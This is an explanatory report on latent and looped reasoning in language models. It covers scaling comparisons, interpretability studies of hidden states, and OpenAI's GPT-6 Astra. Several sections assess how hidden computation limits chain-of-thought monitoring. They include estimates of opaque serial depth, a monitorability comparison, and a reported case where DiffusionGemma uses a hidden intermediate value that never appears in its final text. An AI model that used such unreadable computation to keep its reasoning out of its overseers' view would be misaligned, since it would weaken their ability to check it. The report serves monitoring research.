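In a purely masked model, only the draft carries over from one pass to the next. If the drafts count as readable, the longest hidden computation is a single pass through the layers, as in an ordinary transformer. But a diffusion model that finishes a 256-token text in 14 passes produces only 14 readable states, while a model that writes the same text token by token produces 256. A blank in a draft shows that the model has not yet chosen a token there, but not which tokens were candidates.

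The order in which tokens appear can still be informative. Asked for two sentences on photosynthesis, DiffusionGemma predicted after one pass that everything beyond position 55 would be empty, and the final text had 50 tokens. When writing code, it often settled the main logic before the variable names and comments that come earlier in the program.

DiffusionGemma also sends a vector for each position to the next pass. Like the inputs in Soft Thinking, this vector is a weighted mix of token embeddings. If the sampler rejects a prediction, the visible draft gets a random token at that position, but the vector still contains the prediction, which someone reading only the draft would not see.

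The estimate of opaque serial depth depends heavily on whether these vectors count as readable. If they don't, DiffusionGemma has an upper bound of 608,016 operations over 48 passes, which is 28.6 times the figure for the corresponding Gemma 4 model. With the usual 12 to 16 passes, the bound is about a third of that. If the vectors do count as readable, the bound falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times the Gemma 4 figure. The rule that Sheffield and colleagues proposed would support the higher figure, since it does not treat blends of embeddings as readable.

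The researchers removed most of the hidden detail to find out how much the model relies on it. They kept only the eight most probable tokens in each vector, or only those with a probability above 3%, and flattened the rest. Neither change lowered the model's scores on mathematics, science and programming tests. They also examined the remaining tokens on 800 prompts from real users. With the 3% threshold, more than 85% of the tokens matched or resembled the final token at the same or a nearby position, even in the first passes. The eight-token limit left many tokens they could not explain, most of them probably noise.

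This is fairly good evidence that the vectors mostly hold guesses at the final text. It doesn't show that the unexplained tokens are harmless, and the scores are averages, which could hide individual problems where the discarded detail matters. Checking the vectors also takes work, since a monitor reading just one token per position over 14 passes would have to read 3,584 tokens for every 256 in the output.

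A diffusion model's final text can omit a step that was essential to its calculation. In one experiment, DiffusionGemma had to write a sequence similar to the Fibonacci numbers, with the word "Gold" in place of any 3 in the units digit. In the ordinary Fibonacci sequence, 8, 13, 21 would become 8, 1Gold, 21, but a model would still need the 13 to calculate the 21. DiffusionGemma sometimes solved the task by writing the 3 in its intermediate predictions, using it to calculate later numbers, and then replacing it with "Gold".

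The same researchers ran the only direct comparison of monitorability found so far for these models. Some tests changed the prompt in a way that altered the model's behaviour and checked whether a monitor could tell why. Others used problems with a known set of solution methods and checked whether the monitor could find one in the response. DiffusionGemma was about as monitorable as Gemma 4, although its chains-of-thought were shorter, which usually makes monitoring harder. The tests could not measure how well a monitor would catch outright misbehaviour, such as cheating on an impossible task, because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on the one dataset designed to elicit it.

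The responses in these tests also spanned many canvases. Each finished canvas becomes ordinary text that the next one builds on, so extended reasoning still had to pass through words. The researchers did not test problems that fit within a single canvas, where the model can revise all its reasoning before any of it becomes final. They warn that larger canvases, or extensive training with rewards for correct answers, could make future models harder to read.

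## How latent designs compare with written reasoning at equal cost

Many of the results so far compare a latent design with a competing model of the same size. This can favor a looped model, which does more computation with each parameter. A fair comparison has to hold some resource equal, which could be stored parameters, training compute, compute per answer, or memory used while running. Which one to choose depends on the user's needs. Someone who wants to run a model on a phone may care most about memory, while a company that trains very large models usually cares more about compute.

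Continuous thoughts are easier to compare with written reasoning because the same base model either writes its steps or keeps them in vectors. Researchers only need to compare accuracy and the time each answer takes.

### One looped model, two verdicts

One looped model with 410 million parameters has about 200 million in layers that run once and about 200 million in a block that runs four times. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, estimate that it predicts text about as well as an ordinary model with 580 million parameters, but takes as much compute to train as one with 1 billion.

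| Cost held equal | Size of the ordinary model | Which predicts text better |
|---|---|---|
| Stored parameters | 410 million | The looped model |
| Training compute | 1 billion | The ordinary model |
| Compute per generated token | 1 billion | The ordinary model |
| Size of the KV cache | 1 billion | The ordinary model |

The last two rows follow from the design, since both models run 20 layers of the same width for every token. They therefore do about the same amount of computation and store about the same number of keys and values. Looping saves memory on weights but not on keys and values, which take up a larger share of memory as the text gets longer.

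### What one more loop is worth

Schwethelm and colleagues based these estimates on 116 training runs with one, two, four or eight loops. In every model, the first two and last two layers run once. The looped block has 8, 4 or 2 layers, depending on the loop count, so that each token always passes through 20 layers. They then fitted a single formula to all the runs:

$$L = E + A\,(N_{\text{once}} + r^{\varphi} N_{\text{rec}})^{-\alpha} + B\,D^{-\beta}$$

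$L$ is the prediction error on new text, $N_{\text{once}}$ and $N_{\text{rec}}$ are the numbers of parameters outside and inside the looped block, $r$ is the number of loops, and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The other letters are fitted constants. The important one is $\varphi$, which measures how much the extra loops help. If it were 1, running a block four times would be as good as having four different blocks, and if it were 0, the extra loops would add nothing.

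The fitted exponent is 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53. In the 410-million-parameter model, the looped block therefore counts as $4^{0.46} = 1.89$ blocks, or about 380 million parameters. Adding the 200 million parameters outside the block gives 580 million, but the model uses as much compute as one with $200 + 4 \times 200 = 1{,}000$ million parameters.

Schwethelm and colleagues summarise this as each loop being worth roughly half a block. That figure averages all four passes, including the first, which counts in full. By the same formula, the second pass adds the equivalent of about 75 million parameters, the third 56 million and the fourth 47 million.

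At equal training compute, the looped models always had higher error, by 0.03 to 0.06 nats (the unit of prediction error when using natural logarithms) with two loops and 0.09 to 0.12 with eight. This disadvantage is small, but it did not shrink with scale: in a larger test with four loops, which used about 20 times the compute of the biggest runs in the main experiment, the looped model's error was still 0.061 nats higher.

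Better designs may narrow the gap between looped and ordinary models. When Schwethelm and colleagues carried two parallel copies of the hidden state from loop to loop and let the model mix them, $\varphi$ rose to 0.65. This comparison somewhat favors the looped models, because the ordinary models did not get the same improvement. Backpropagating through only the last loops, as Huginn's developers did, lowered $\varphi$ to 0.38. It also lowered the prediction error, because the compute saved allowed training on more text.

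These results all concern text prediction. On mathematical word problems and simple reasoning tasks, Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference between looped and ordinary models, and they consider the effect on reasoning unresolved. Huang and colleagues found that loops recovered most of the benefit of extra layers on GSM8K but little of it on factual recall, which suggests that a single exponent for text prediction may understate the value of loops for reasoning.

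### More loops or more data

Prairie and colleagues used Parcae to study whether extra training compute should go to more text or more loops when the model's size is fixed.

They trained models with 140 million and 370 million parameters and found that the best answer is both. The optimal number of loops grew with compute to the power of 0.40, and the optimal number of tokens to the power of 0.78. With ten times the compute, a developer should use about 2.5 times as many loops and 6 times as much text. (The product can exceed ten because only the middle third of the layers repeats.)

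The benchmark results are less consistent, and at small budgets the version without loops often did better. With 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, for example, the smaller model scored 10.5 on a collection of language tests without loops and 9.0 with the recommended two. At the largest budget for each of the two model sizes, looping raised the score by 1.2 and 2.0 points, probably because a small model gains less and less from additional text, so loops eventually become the better use of compute.

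These results are compatible with an exponent of 0.46, because Prairie and colleagues kept the ordinary model's size fixed. Their 770-million-parameter looped model scored 25.1 on the same tests, against 25.5 for an ordinary model with 1.3 billion parameters, which is impressive if storage is the constraint. But the looped model ran a third of its layers eight times, so by a rough count it did twice as much computation per token as the larger model.

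### Loopie's claim to win at equal training cost

In *Loop the Loopies!* (2026), Gao, Chen and colleagues claim that looped models can beat ordinary ones even at matched training compute. Their main model, Loopie, is a mixture-of-experts model with 20 billion parameters, of which it uses 2 billion for each token. It runs each layer twice before moving to the next, whereas Huginn and Ouro run through several layers and then repeat the whole sequence. Within a single token, the output of Loopie's last layer therefore never returns to an earlier layer.

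Gao and colleagues started from the design of an ordinary Qwen3 model with 48 layers and 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are used per token. Halving the number of layers and running each one twice leaves computation unchanged but halves the memory needed for intermediate results during training. This let each chip process twice as many texts at once, which is more efficient. They used the time saved to train a larger model, with 27 layers instead of 24 and vectors 12.5% wider.

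Loopie's developers also trained their own copy of the ordinary model on 800 billion tokens. Loopie was behind at first, but it overtook the ordinary model after about 600 billion tokens and stayed ahead. In four smaller pairs, with ordinary models of 0.15 billion to 1 billion parameters, the looped model performed better each time.

"Matched compute" here means that a training step takes the same time on the same hardware. Loopie still does about 1.42 times as many operations per token as the ordinary model. Time is a reasonable measure for a developer who pays for chips by the hour, but the result depends on the hardware and software, and a different way of saving memory might have sped up the ordinary model too. The result also doesn't contradict the scaling law from Schwethelm and colleagues, who counted operations. Loopie still does the extra operations when people use the finished model,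 although its weights need a third less memory.

The eight benchmarks in this comparison mostly test knowledge, common sense and school science. None is a dedicated test of mathematics or programming, so they provide little evidence about reasoning.

After further training, Loopie reasons well, but it does so in text. Gao and colleagues allowed it 32,000 tokens per response during reinforcement learning, then raised the limit to 64,000 when more than 10% of responses reached it. The final model scored 92.1% on AIME 2024, compared with 90.1% for the reasoning version of the Qwen3 model, and the two tied on AIME 2025. The two models were trained too differently for these scores to isolate the effect of looping.

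### Koi-4B and shorter answers

Loopie always uses two loops. Koi-4B, an NVIDIA model with 4 billion parameters, can run with one, two, three or four, so the same model can be compared at different loop counts. This comparison is informative only if the model works properly with one loop. Earlier looped models performed badly with one loop, so part of their gain from more loops only made up for that weakness.

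Ladhak, Acharya and colleagues (2026) largely solved this problem in *One Model to Loop Them All*. A learned gate controls how far each loop moves the hidden state, and each training update mixes examples with different loop counts. They compared two looped models with ordinary counterparts trained on the same data. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 65.1% on ten benchmarks with one loop and 72.4% with four, compared with 65.7% for its counterpart. A mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion active per token, scored 66.1% with one loop and 70.8% with four, compared with 65.0% for its counterpart.

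The looped models needed just 16% more training compute because they looped only during the last quarter of training. But four loops doubled the time the smaller model took to generate each token. Ladhak and colleagues did not include an ordinary model that was equally slow, which could have been considerably larger.

Koi-4B uses this method with more training data and additional training in written reasoning. The table shows its estimated score on version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of agent tasks, science, programming and long documents.

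| Loops | Layers per token | Index estimate | Tokens per answer (one loop = 1) | Generation time per answer (one loop = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 18 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 76 | 26 | 0.78 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 100 | 28 | 0.70 | – |
| 4 | 124 | 29 | 0.67 | about 1.4 |

The second loop accounts for 8 of the 11 points gained. It makes each answer only about 6% slower, because the model takes longer to generate each token but writes shorter answers, which nearly makes up the time. With one loop, Koi-4B matches Qwen3.5-4B, and with two it matches a Gemma 4 model that has 26 billion parameters.

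Ladhak and colleagues consider the shorter answers consistent with loops replacing some of the written reasoning. With four loops, the model writes a third fewer tokens than with one, but each token goes through 2.4 times as many layers, so an average answer takes about 60% more passes through a layer.

The individual benchmarks also complicate this explanation. On Terminal-Bench, where the model carries out tasks on a computer's command line, four loops halved the number of tokens and raised the score from 12.1% to 28.0%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the score doubled from 5.9% to 11.9% while the number of tokens fell by only 2.5%. A better model makes fewer mistakes on a long task and redoes less work, so it writes fewer tokens even if the loops haven't replaced any written steps. The evidence that they have is suggestive at best without a comparison to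 an ordinary model with the same scores, which might write equally short answers.

All these scores come from tests the developers ran themselves, once per setting. Koi-4B has no ordinary counterpart with the same training. Artificial Analysis did not produce the index estimates.

Koi-4B can also keep only the last loop's keys and values. At four loops, this reduces the KV cache from 2.5 times its one-loop size to its one-loop size, and lowers scores by no more than 3 percentage points on any of the benchmarks tested this way. But this is another case where sharing the cache lets hidden computation continue from one token to the next.

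### Continuous thoughts at 3 billion parameters

CODI nearly matched written reasoning on GPT-2 but fell further behind on a billion-parameter model. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) reports that no earlier latent method had matched written reasoning in mathematics above a billion parameters, and that the gap grew with model size.

The same paper introduces LOTUS, which combines continuous thoughts with loops. It inserts blocks of trainable placeholder vectors between the question and the answer, then runs the whole sequence through the base model several times. This updates all the latent positions in parallel, whereas Coconut has to finish each one before starting the next. With 3 billion parameters, LOTUS matched written reasoning on GSM8K and finished the thinking phase 2.5 times faster. When the written solutions used full sentences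 instead of equations, it was 6.9 times faster at similar accuracy. These figures exclude the time for reading the question and writing the answer, so the overall speed-up is smaller.

*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) measures the full time to answer one question at a time on one GPU. Its method, FLaRe, turns random noise into latent thoughts in a few steps, much as diffusion does. FLaRe kept 97% of the accuracy of written reasoning and was 3.9 times faster. CODI, another latent method, kept 94% and was twice as fast as written reasoning. But FLaRe's advantage over other latent methods shrinks in larger models. On GSM8K, it led KaVa by 6.9 points at 0.5 billion parameters and 2.6 points at 1 billion, and was about equal to it at 3 billion.

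On grade-school mathematics, then, latent designs now lose little or no accuracy compared with written reasoning. But the written solutions to these problems are short, while those to competition problems can run to thousands of tokens. These papers don't test whether a few dozen vectors could replace reasoning of that length.

The tests on larger models, such as Soft Thinking on QwQ-32B and the 14-billion-parameter chess model, gave no clear evidence that continuous thoughts can replace written steps in models of that size.

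### Small networks that solve puzzles

Some of the most striking results for reasoning without text come from networks far smaller than any language model discussed here. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from 2025, has about 27 million parameters. According to *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), it has two four-layer modules. One module runs several times for every update of the other. HRM takes in a whole puzzle at once and fills in the solution without writing any steps.

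*CosmicFish-HRM* (2026) credits HRM with strong results on Sudoku, mazes and ARC-style puzzles, in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples, but notes that HRM was not designed as a language model and cannot produce open-ended text.

HRM's performance more likely comes from repetition and from how it trains on its successive attempts than from its split into two modules. The original explanation was that the slower module plans while the faster one works out the details. However, *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) cites two later ablation studies, which change or remove parts of a system to see which ones matter, and reports that the split is not the main reason for HRM's performance. One of these studies introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a simpler puzzle-solver.

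In *Solve the Loop* (2026), Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad present a related design, the Attractor Model. A version with 27 million parameters, trained on about 1,000 examples, solved 91.4% of a hard Sudoku set and 93.1% of a hard maze set. They report that DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini solved none, but those are general models from early 2025, while the small network only solves puzzles. They also warn that earlier solvers of this kind, such as TRM, can get worse or fail completely as they get larger, whereas the Attractor Model improved.

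The Attractor Model also works as a language model. An ordinary transformer makes a first prediction, and a smaller looped module refines it until another loop would hardly change it. With 770 million parameters, the model outperformed an ordinary transformer with 1.3 billion that had trained on twice as many tokens. But during training, the first prediction moved so close to the refined one that removing the loops afterwards did little harm. The loops seem to have helped this model more during training than when reasoning about a particular question.

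### Where latent steps help, and where the tests stop

Latent steps seem to work best when a model can reach a definite answer by applying the same few operations repeatedly, as in a maze, a Sudoku or a short calculation. They help much less with factual recall. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) cites theoretical work by Xu and Sato, who find that latent thoughts allow more efficient parallel computation, while written reasoning is better when a model has to approximate a difficult solution by random sampling. Coconut's thoughts are the same on every attempt, so they don't allow such sampling.

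Controlled tests of looping use models with up to 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time. Direct comparisons of trained continuous thoughts with written reasoning in mathematics use models with up to 3 billion parameters. These models are all small compared with the strongest current ones, and CODI's results show that success at one size may not carry over to the next.

Leaving aside what GPT-6 Astra can do without writing, all the strong language models in these comparisons still write out their reasoning. Ouro and Loopie both write long solutions to competition problems. Even with four loops, Koi-4B writes about 11,500 tokens per question on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The models that reason without text are either small ones solving grade-school problems or specialized ones that can't hold a conversation.

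## What researchers find when they read the hidden states

A model that reasons in vectors doesn't write out its steps, but researchers can record the vectors and try to work out what they contain. They have done this mostly with Huginn, Ouro, Coconut and CODI, which are small enough to study closely.

### Decoding, probing and changing a state

Suppose a looped model has run its layers once on the cafeteria problem, and we want to know whether its hidden state already encodes the number of apples left after lunch, 3.

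The quickest test is the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to an intermediate state as if it were the last one:

$$p = \text{softmax}(U \cdot \text{norm}(h))$$

Here $h$ is the state and $U$ is the matrix that normally produces the score for each token. If "3" scores highest, the state resembles one from which the model would write "3". But $U$ is suited to final states, and an intermediate state may store the number in a form that $U$ can't decode. A list of meaningless tokens therefore doesn't show that the state holds no information.

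A probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states. We could run the model on thousands of similar problems, label each state with the number of apples left, and train the probe to predict the label. If it predicts accurately on new problems, the states contain information about that number, possibly in a form the logit lens would not reveal. However, a powerful probe may do part of the calculation itself. For example, if the state contains only the 23 and the 20, the probe could learn to subtract.

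Neither method shows that the model uses what it stores. To test this, researchers change the state and see whether the answer changes. For example, they could swap in the state from a problem in which 4 apples were left. If the answer goes from 9 to 10, the model almost certainly uses the number stored there. If the answer stays at 9, the model may not use the state, or it may read another copy of the number from the keys and values of earlier tokens. Replacing the state with random noise is less informative, since a wrong answer may only mean that the model can't handle unfamiliar input.

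### Looking for steps in Huginn's loops

*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* examined Huginn with 16 loops on problems such as (9 + 8) × 2, prompted with instructions and examples that made it answer immediately. The researchers decoded the state after each of the four layers in the looped core, using both the logit lens and a "coda lens", which first runs the state through Huginn's two-layer coda.

After the fourth layer, where each loop ends, the logit lens produced words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens decoded the same state as 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2. After the first layer, the logit lens produced numbers and the coda lens produced words such as "answer" and "clarification". Someone who used only the logit lens at the end of each loop could have wrongly concluded that the state had nothing to do with arithmetic.

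The researchers then looked for successive reasoning steps in 67 problems that Huginn had answered correctly. In 2 × 3 + 1, for instance, the intermediate result is 6 and the final result is 7. If the loops worked like written steps, 6 should rise in the list of predictions before 7. Instead, both rose quickly in the first few loops, and the final result was generally ahead. The two swapped places around the sixth loop in most examples, which might mean the model was re-evaluating its answer, but the researchers leave this open.

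The paper found little evidence of step-by-step reasoning, although its tools could have missed a subtler form. Huginn's results without written steps also suggest that it does little such reasoning. It solved only 19% of the arithmetic problems, and its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 3.1% with 4 loops to 4.9% with 32.

### Loops that revise a guess

*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) found clearer patterns in Huginn on 260 multiple-choice questions. Cui and Ye ran the model for 30 loops and decoded its state through the coda after each one. When asked what starfish are classified as, Huginn first spread its probability about evenly over the four options, then favoured "fish", and finally settled on the correct answer, "echinoderm".

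Cui and Ye call this backtracking if one answer leads for at least three loops in a row and another then leads for at least three and becomes the final answer. It happened on 32% of questions. In 72% of these cases, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. (The paper compares this with a chance level of 25%, but its figures for the three wrong options add up to 100%, so a third would be a fairer comparison.)

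Huginn was 34% more accurate on questions where it backtracked. Those questions may differ from the rest in other ways, so the difference doesn't prove Cui and Ye's conclusion that revising the answer made Huginn more accurate. Almost half of the revised answers were also wrong.

The test of difficulty is more convincing because it changes only the answer options. Huginn took 54% more loops to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated. When none of the options was correct, its probabilities stayed spread out through all 30 loops.

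Readouts from the first few loops need some caution because Huginn's coda was rarely trained on such early states. By the formula Geiping and colleagues used to draw loop counts, only about one draw in a thousand would have been four loops or fewer. This weakens Cui and Ye's argument that every state is exactly decodable because Huginn trained with random loop counts.

In *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, Luo and Yu (2026) followed the answers of Huginn and Ouro on MMLU and on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. The table compares Huginn's answer after a given loop with its answer after loop 32, for 128 questions from each benchmark.

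| Questions and loop | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong | From one wrong answer to another | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, loop 4 | 24 | 7 | 30 | 67 |
| MMLU, loop 16 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 108 |
| MMLU, loop 24 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 120 |
| ARC-Challenge, loop 4 | 23 | 27 | 51 | 27 |
| ARC-Challenge, loop 16 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 99 |
| ARC-Challenge, loop 24 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 117 |

On MMLU, the loops after the fourth corrected more answers than they spoiled, but those after the sixteenth brought no improvement. On ARC-Challenge, there was no clear gain at any of these points. Huginn ended with 27 correct answers, fewer than the 32 expected from guessing, so it was probably switching between options it couldn't distinguish. A changed answer therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model detected an error.

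The readout also depends on how researchers ask the question. For the table, Luo and Yu showed the model all the options and compared the probabilities of the option labels. They also scored the full text of each answer without showing the model the options. On 32 questions from each set, the label readouts at loops 8, 16 and 24 disagreed with the final answer about 35% of the time, while the text readouts disagreed only about 7% of the time. The two methods gave the same final answer on only 10 of the 32 ARC-Challenge questions and 12 of the 32 MMLU questions.

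An answer can also stay the same while its score changes considerably. Suppose three options have scores of 5, 3 and 1, and later loops add 2, 1 and 4. The first option still wins, by 7 to 4 and 5, although the third gained more than the original lead of 2. In general, option $a$ stays ahead if

$$\delta_b - \delta_a < s_a - s_b$$

for every other option $b$, where $s$ is an option's current score and $\delta$ is the change still to come. Luo and Yu found that tracking which option gains on which, as well as the size of the changes, would identify the lasting answer earlier, by 22% to 34% of the total number of loops. But this works only in hindsight, because the test requires the final scores.

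The changes get much smaller in later loops. On MMLU, the average squared change in Huginn's preferences between options was 0.61 over four loops near the start and 0.003 over four loops near the end. Together, these studies suggest that Huginn's loops mostly revise a guess until it settles, at least when the answer is short. They provide little evidence that each loop performs a separate step, but they can't rule it out, because these readouts show an intermediate result only if the state makes it likely as the next token.

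### Telling right answers from wrong ones

*Latent Thinking Optimization* tests whether Huginn's hidden states reveal that an answer will be wrong. Huginn starts from random noise, so the researchers could sample several attempts at the same problem. They trained a classifier on the sequence of states over 32 loops to predict whether each attempt would be correct.

The classifier's AUC is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct attempt above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It reached almost 1.0 on SVAMP, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and about 0.8 on MBPP, a set of Python programming tasks. The classifier improved as it received states from more loops, then levelled off. States that led to correct answers also tended to lie closer together than those that led to incorrect ones.

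Such a classifier can help choose among several attempts, as it does in the paper, but it doesn't identify the mistake in a failed one. Part of its success may come from recognising easy problems, because attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. The paper plots cases in which right and wrong attempts at one problem diverge, but these are selected examples.

The paper reports that its method also works on ordinary models without loops when applied to the states from successive layers instead of successive loops. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) cites evidence that, before an ordinary reasoning model has written out its reasoning, its hidden states can predict whether the answer will be correct. It adds that such results don't identify a single layer or vector where the reasoning takes place.

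### Thoughts that models can do without

Interpreting a continuous thought is useful only if the model needs it. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B with six thoughts, then cut the thoughts short by inserting the end marker early. On the logic datasets ProntoQA and ProsQA, the models nearly always gave the same answer with no thoughts as with all six. Models that wrote out their reasoning needed 47% to 98% of their steps.

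They also trained models that could answer directly, write out their steps or use continuous thoughts, so that all three modes had the same training data. On the logic datasets, continuous thoughts and direct answers scored within 0.4 percentage points of each other. On GSM8K, continuous thoughts beat direct answers by at most 5.9 points, and written reasoning beat continuous thoughts by 3.5 to 29.3 points.

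In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, either to write out their reasoning steps or to use five Coconut thoughts. Each model then answered MMLU questions using the steps or thoughts it had produced for a different question.

| Model | Accuracy with written steps, before and after the swap (%) | Accuracy with continuous thoughts, before and after (%) | Answers changed, written steps and thoughts (%) |
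|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8, 43.4 | 60.9, 61.0 | 52.8, 17.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2, 25.3 | 39.7, 40.6 | 73.1, 7.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2, 37.3 | 71.3, 69.9 | 62.3, 11.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5, 23.7 | 74.4, 71.0 | 74.9, 23.1 |

Swapping the written steps greatly reduced the models' accuracy, while swapping the continuous thoughts hardly affected it. Smaller, targeted changes gave similar results. The researchers used probes to find a direction in the hidden states that distinguishes harmful requests from safe ones, then shifted the states along it. In Llama 3 8B, this changed the output as intended 50% of the time for written steps and 5% of the time for continuous thoughts.

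These models made little use of their thoughts on MMLU, but they had learned to produce them on ProntoQA, which Coconut can solve without any thoughts. The swap therefore doesn't show what would happen in a model that needed them. Kshirsagar's chess model also still worked when random noise replaced its thoughts. It is a useful second case because it was trained and tested on the same task.

### Reading arithmetic in the thoughts

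Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that their original models did need some latent thoughts on GSM8K, so they decoded the thoughts on that benchmark. One problem asks how long Carmen spends on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The expected steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. When they applied the logit lens to Coconut, the top numbers at successive points were 30, 40 and 70.

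To check this on a larger scale, researchers looked for each expected step among the ten most probable tokens at each thought. They found a complete solution in 65% to 93% of the problems that the models answered correctly. Steps from other, randomly chosen problems appeared only 2% to 8% of the time, so the matches weren't simply a result of checking ten tokens per thought.

These figures allow numbers from the question to count as inputs to a step. When those numbers were excluded, the rate was still 65% for Coconut on GPT-2 but only 8% to 17% for the other three models, whose thoughts mostly contained intermediate results. Expected solutions also appeared in 24% to 36% of the problems the models got wrong.

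Dilgren and Wiegreffe also developed a method that doesn't require knowing the solution. They propose a calculation that would produce the decoded number, then change one of the numbers in the question to see whether the decoded number changes as predicted. If Carmen solves 4 crosswords instead of 3, for example, the 30 should become 40. For Coconut on GPT-2, this confirmed a full solution in 93% of correctly answered problems when only one of three tests per step had to succeed, and in 67% when all three did. The rates were much lower for wrong answers, and Coconut did up to 49 points worse on Llama than on GPT-2.

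This is good evidence that the thoughts follow the calculation. It doesn't prove that the model uses them to reach the answer, because the test changes the question and not the thoughts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe make this point too, and add that the thoughts may be readable only because Coconut and CODI learned from written steps. Models that learn latent reasoning another way could be much harder to decode.

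### Whether a thought holds several paths

Zhu, Hao and colleagues proved that a continuous thought can hold many possible routes at once. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) looked for this in three kinds of model and found it only in small ones trained from scratch.

The first, QwQ-32B with Soft Thinking, treated a mixed input much like its most probable token alone, as Wu and colleagues had also found. The two inputs produced hidden states with an average cosine similarity of 0.996. The mixes also contained little to explore. Their average entropy was 0.18, roughly that of two tokens weighted 95% and 5%, and many combined punctuation marks or other tokens that don't represent different lines of reasoning.

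The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-2 and three SmolLM2 models on ProsQA with Coconut's curriculum. Removing all the latent thoughts lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. Under the logit lens, the final answer ranked highest from the first step onwards, whereas in a model with written reasoning the next step ranked highest until the end. The Coconut models apparently found the answer while processing the question, then copied it from one thought to the next.

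The third group consisted of small transformers trained from scratch on a simplified version of ProsQA. Their thoughts gave the most probability to the correct next point and a considerable share to its neighbours. The answers depended on these thoughts, and a two-layer model scored 94.5% with them and 13.8% without. The 13.8% probably exaggerates the thoughts' importance, since guessing would score 50%. These models had learned to output the first point on the route after one thought, the second after two, and so on, so without thoughts they may have output an early point instead of the answer.

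Wide hidden states mattered more than extra layers. Among models with about 15 million parameters, one with 2 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers scored 96.0% with thoughts and 30.9% without. One with 12 layers and hidden states of 320 numbers scored 72.4% with thoughts and 70.0% without, so it barely used them. This fits the proof, which requires enough dimensions to keep the possible points apart.

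Pre-training may explain why the larger models don't search in this way. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave Pythia-1B, an ordinary language model, equal mixes of random tokens. Its last layers narrowed these down to a few predictions. An untrained copy didn't do this, and the effect grew steadily during pre-training. Superposition is possible and can emerge in training, but there is little sign of it in the pretrained models people would want to use.

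### Whether loops make a model easier to read

A model trained with different loop counts must be able to turn its hidden state into a prediction after many of its loops. Ouro trains on predictions after every loop. An ordinary transformer's middle layers don't have to support predictions this way, so looping may keep the hidden states closer to words. Cui and Ye call looped models a "uniquely transparent" way to vary computation. A developer could record the prediction after each loop and mark the tokens for which it changed, to see where the extra computation made a difference.

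This advantage depends on how the model is trained. If a model always runs the same number of loops and predicts only after the last one, training does not particularly encourage earlier states to be decodable. Even in Huginn, the coda gave sensible results only at the end of a loop and could not reliably decode the output of the loop's other three layers.

More importantly, a readout contains far less than a written argument. It shows which token the model would write next if it stopped there. For the starfish question, it shows the answer changing from "fish" to "echinoderm", but not why. In the middle of a long answer, the next token may be "the" after every loop, whatever else the state contains. The model also continues from the whole vector, not from the readout.

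A looped model is plausibly easier to read than an ordinary model that runs as many layers in sequence, because its state can be decoded after each loop. But it is probably harder to read than an ordinary model with the same number of parameters, because it does more hidden computation between tokens.

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, may make longer descriptions of hidden states possible. One fine-tuned copy of a model describes an activation (one of the model's internal vectors) in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. If the reconstruction is close, the description has captured much of what was in the vector.

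No one appears to have published a test of this method on a looped model. It should be possible in principle, but the copies would probably have to learn to describe states from different loops, which may store the same information in different ways. Even a close reconstruction could miss a small but important detail.

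## GPT-6 Astra: looping reported in a frontier model

OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026 but keeps the weights private, so outsiders can't record its hidden states as they can with Huginn and Ouro, which anyone can download. They know about its design only from a news report, a few statements by OpenAI staff and tests of what the model can do.

### What OpenAI has confirmed

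About two days before Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that the model uses "recurrent depth", another name for looping. Astra still writes a chain-of-thought in text.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X in a statement that Raschka quotes at length. He wrote that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He added that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting harder for reasons that did not depend on architecture. He neither confirmed nor denied looping in the statement.

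Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, reports that Pachocki and several colleagues also said OpenAI had limited its use of the looped architecture to keep the model's reasoning legible. This is close to confirmation, but it is a journalist's paraphrase. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, covers reinforcement learning but does not mention loops. About a week after the launch, Raschka found no official confirmation, though he thought looping highly likely. The newsletter Understanding AI later treated it as fact. Astra very probably loops, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a loop count, so any specific number is a guess.

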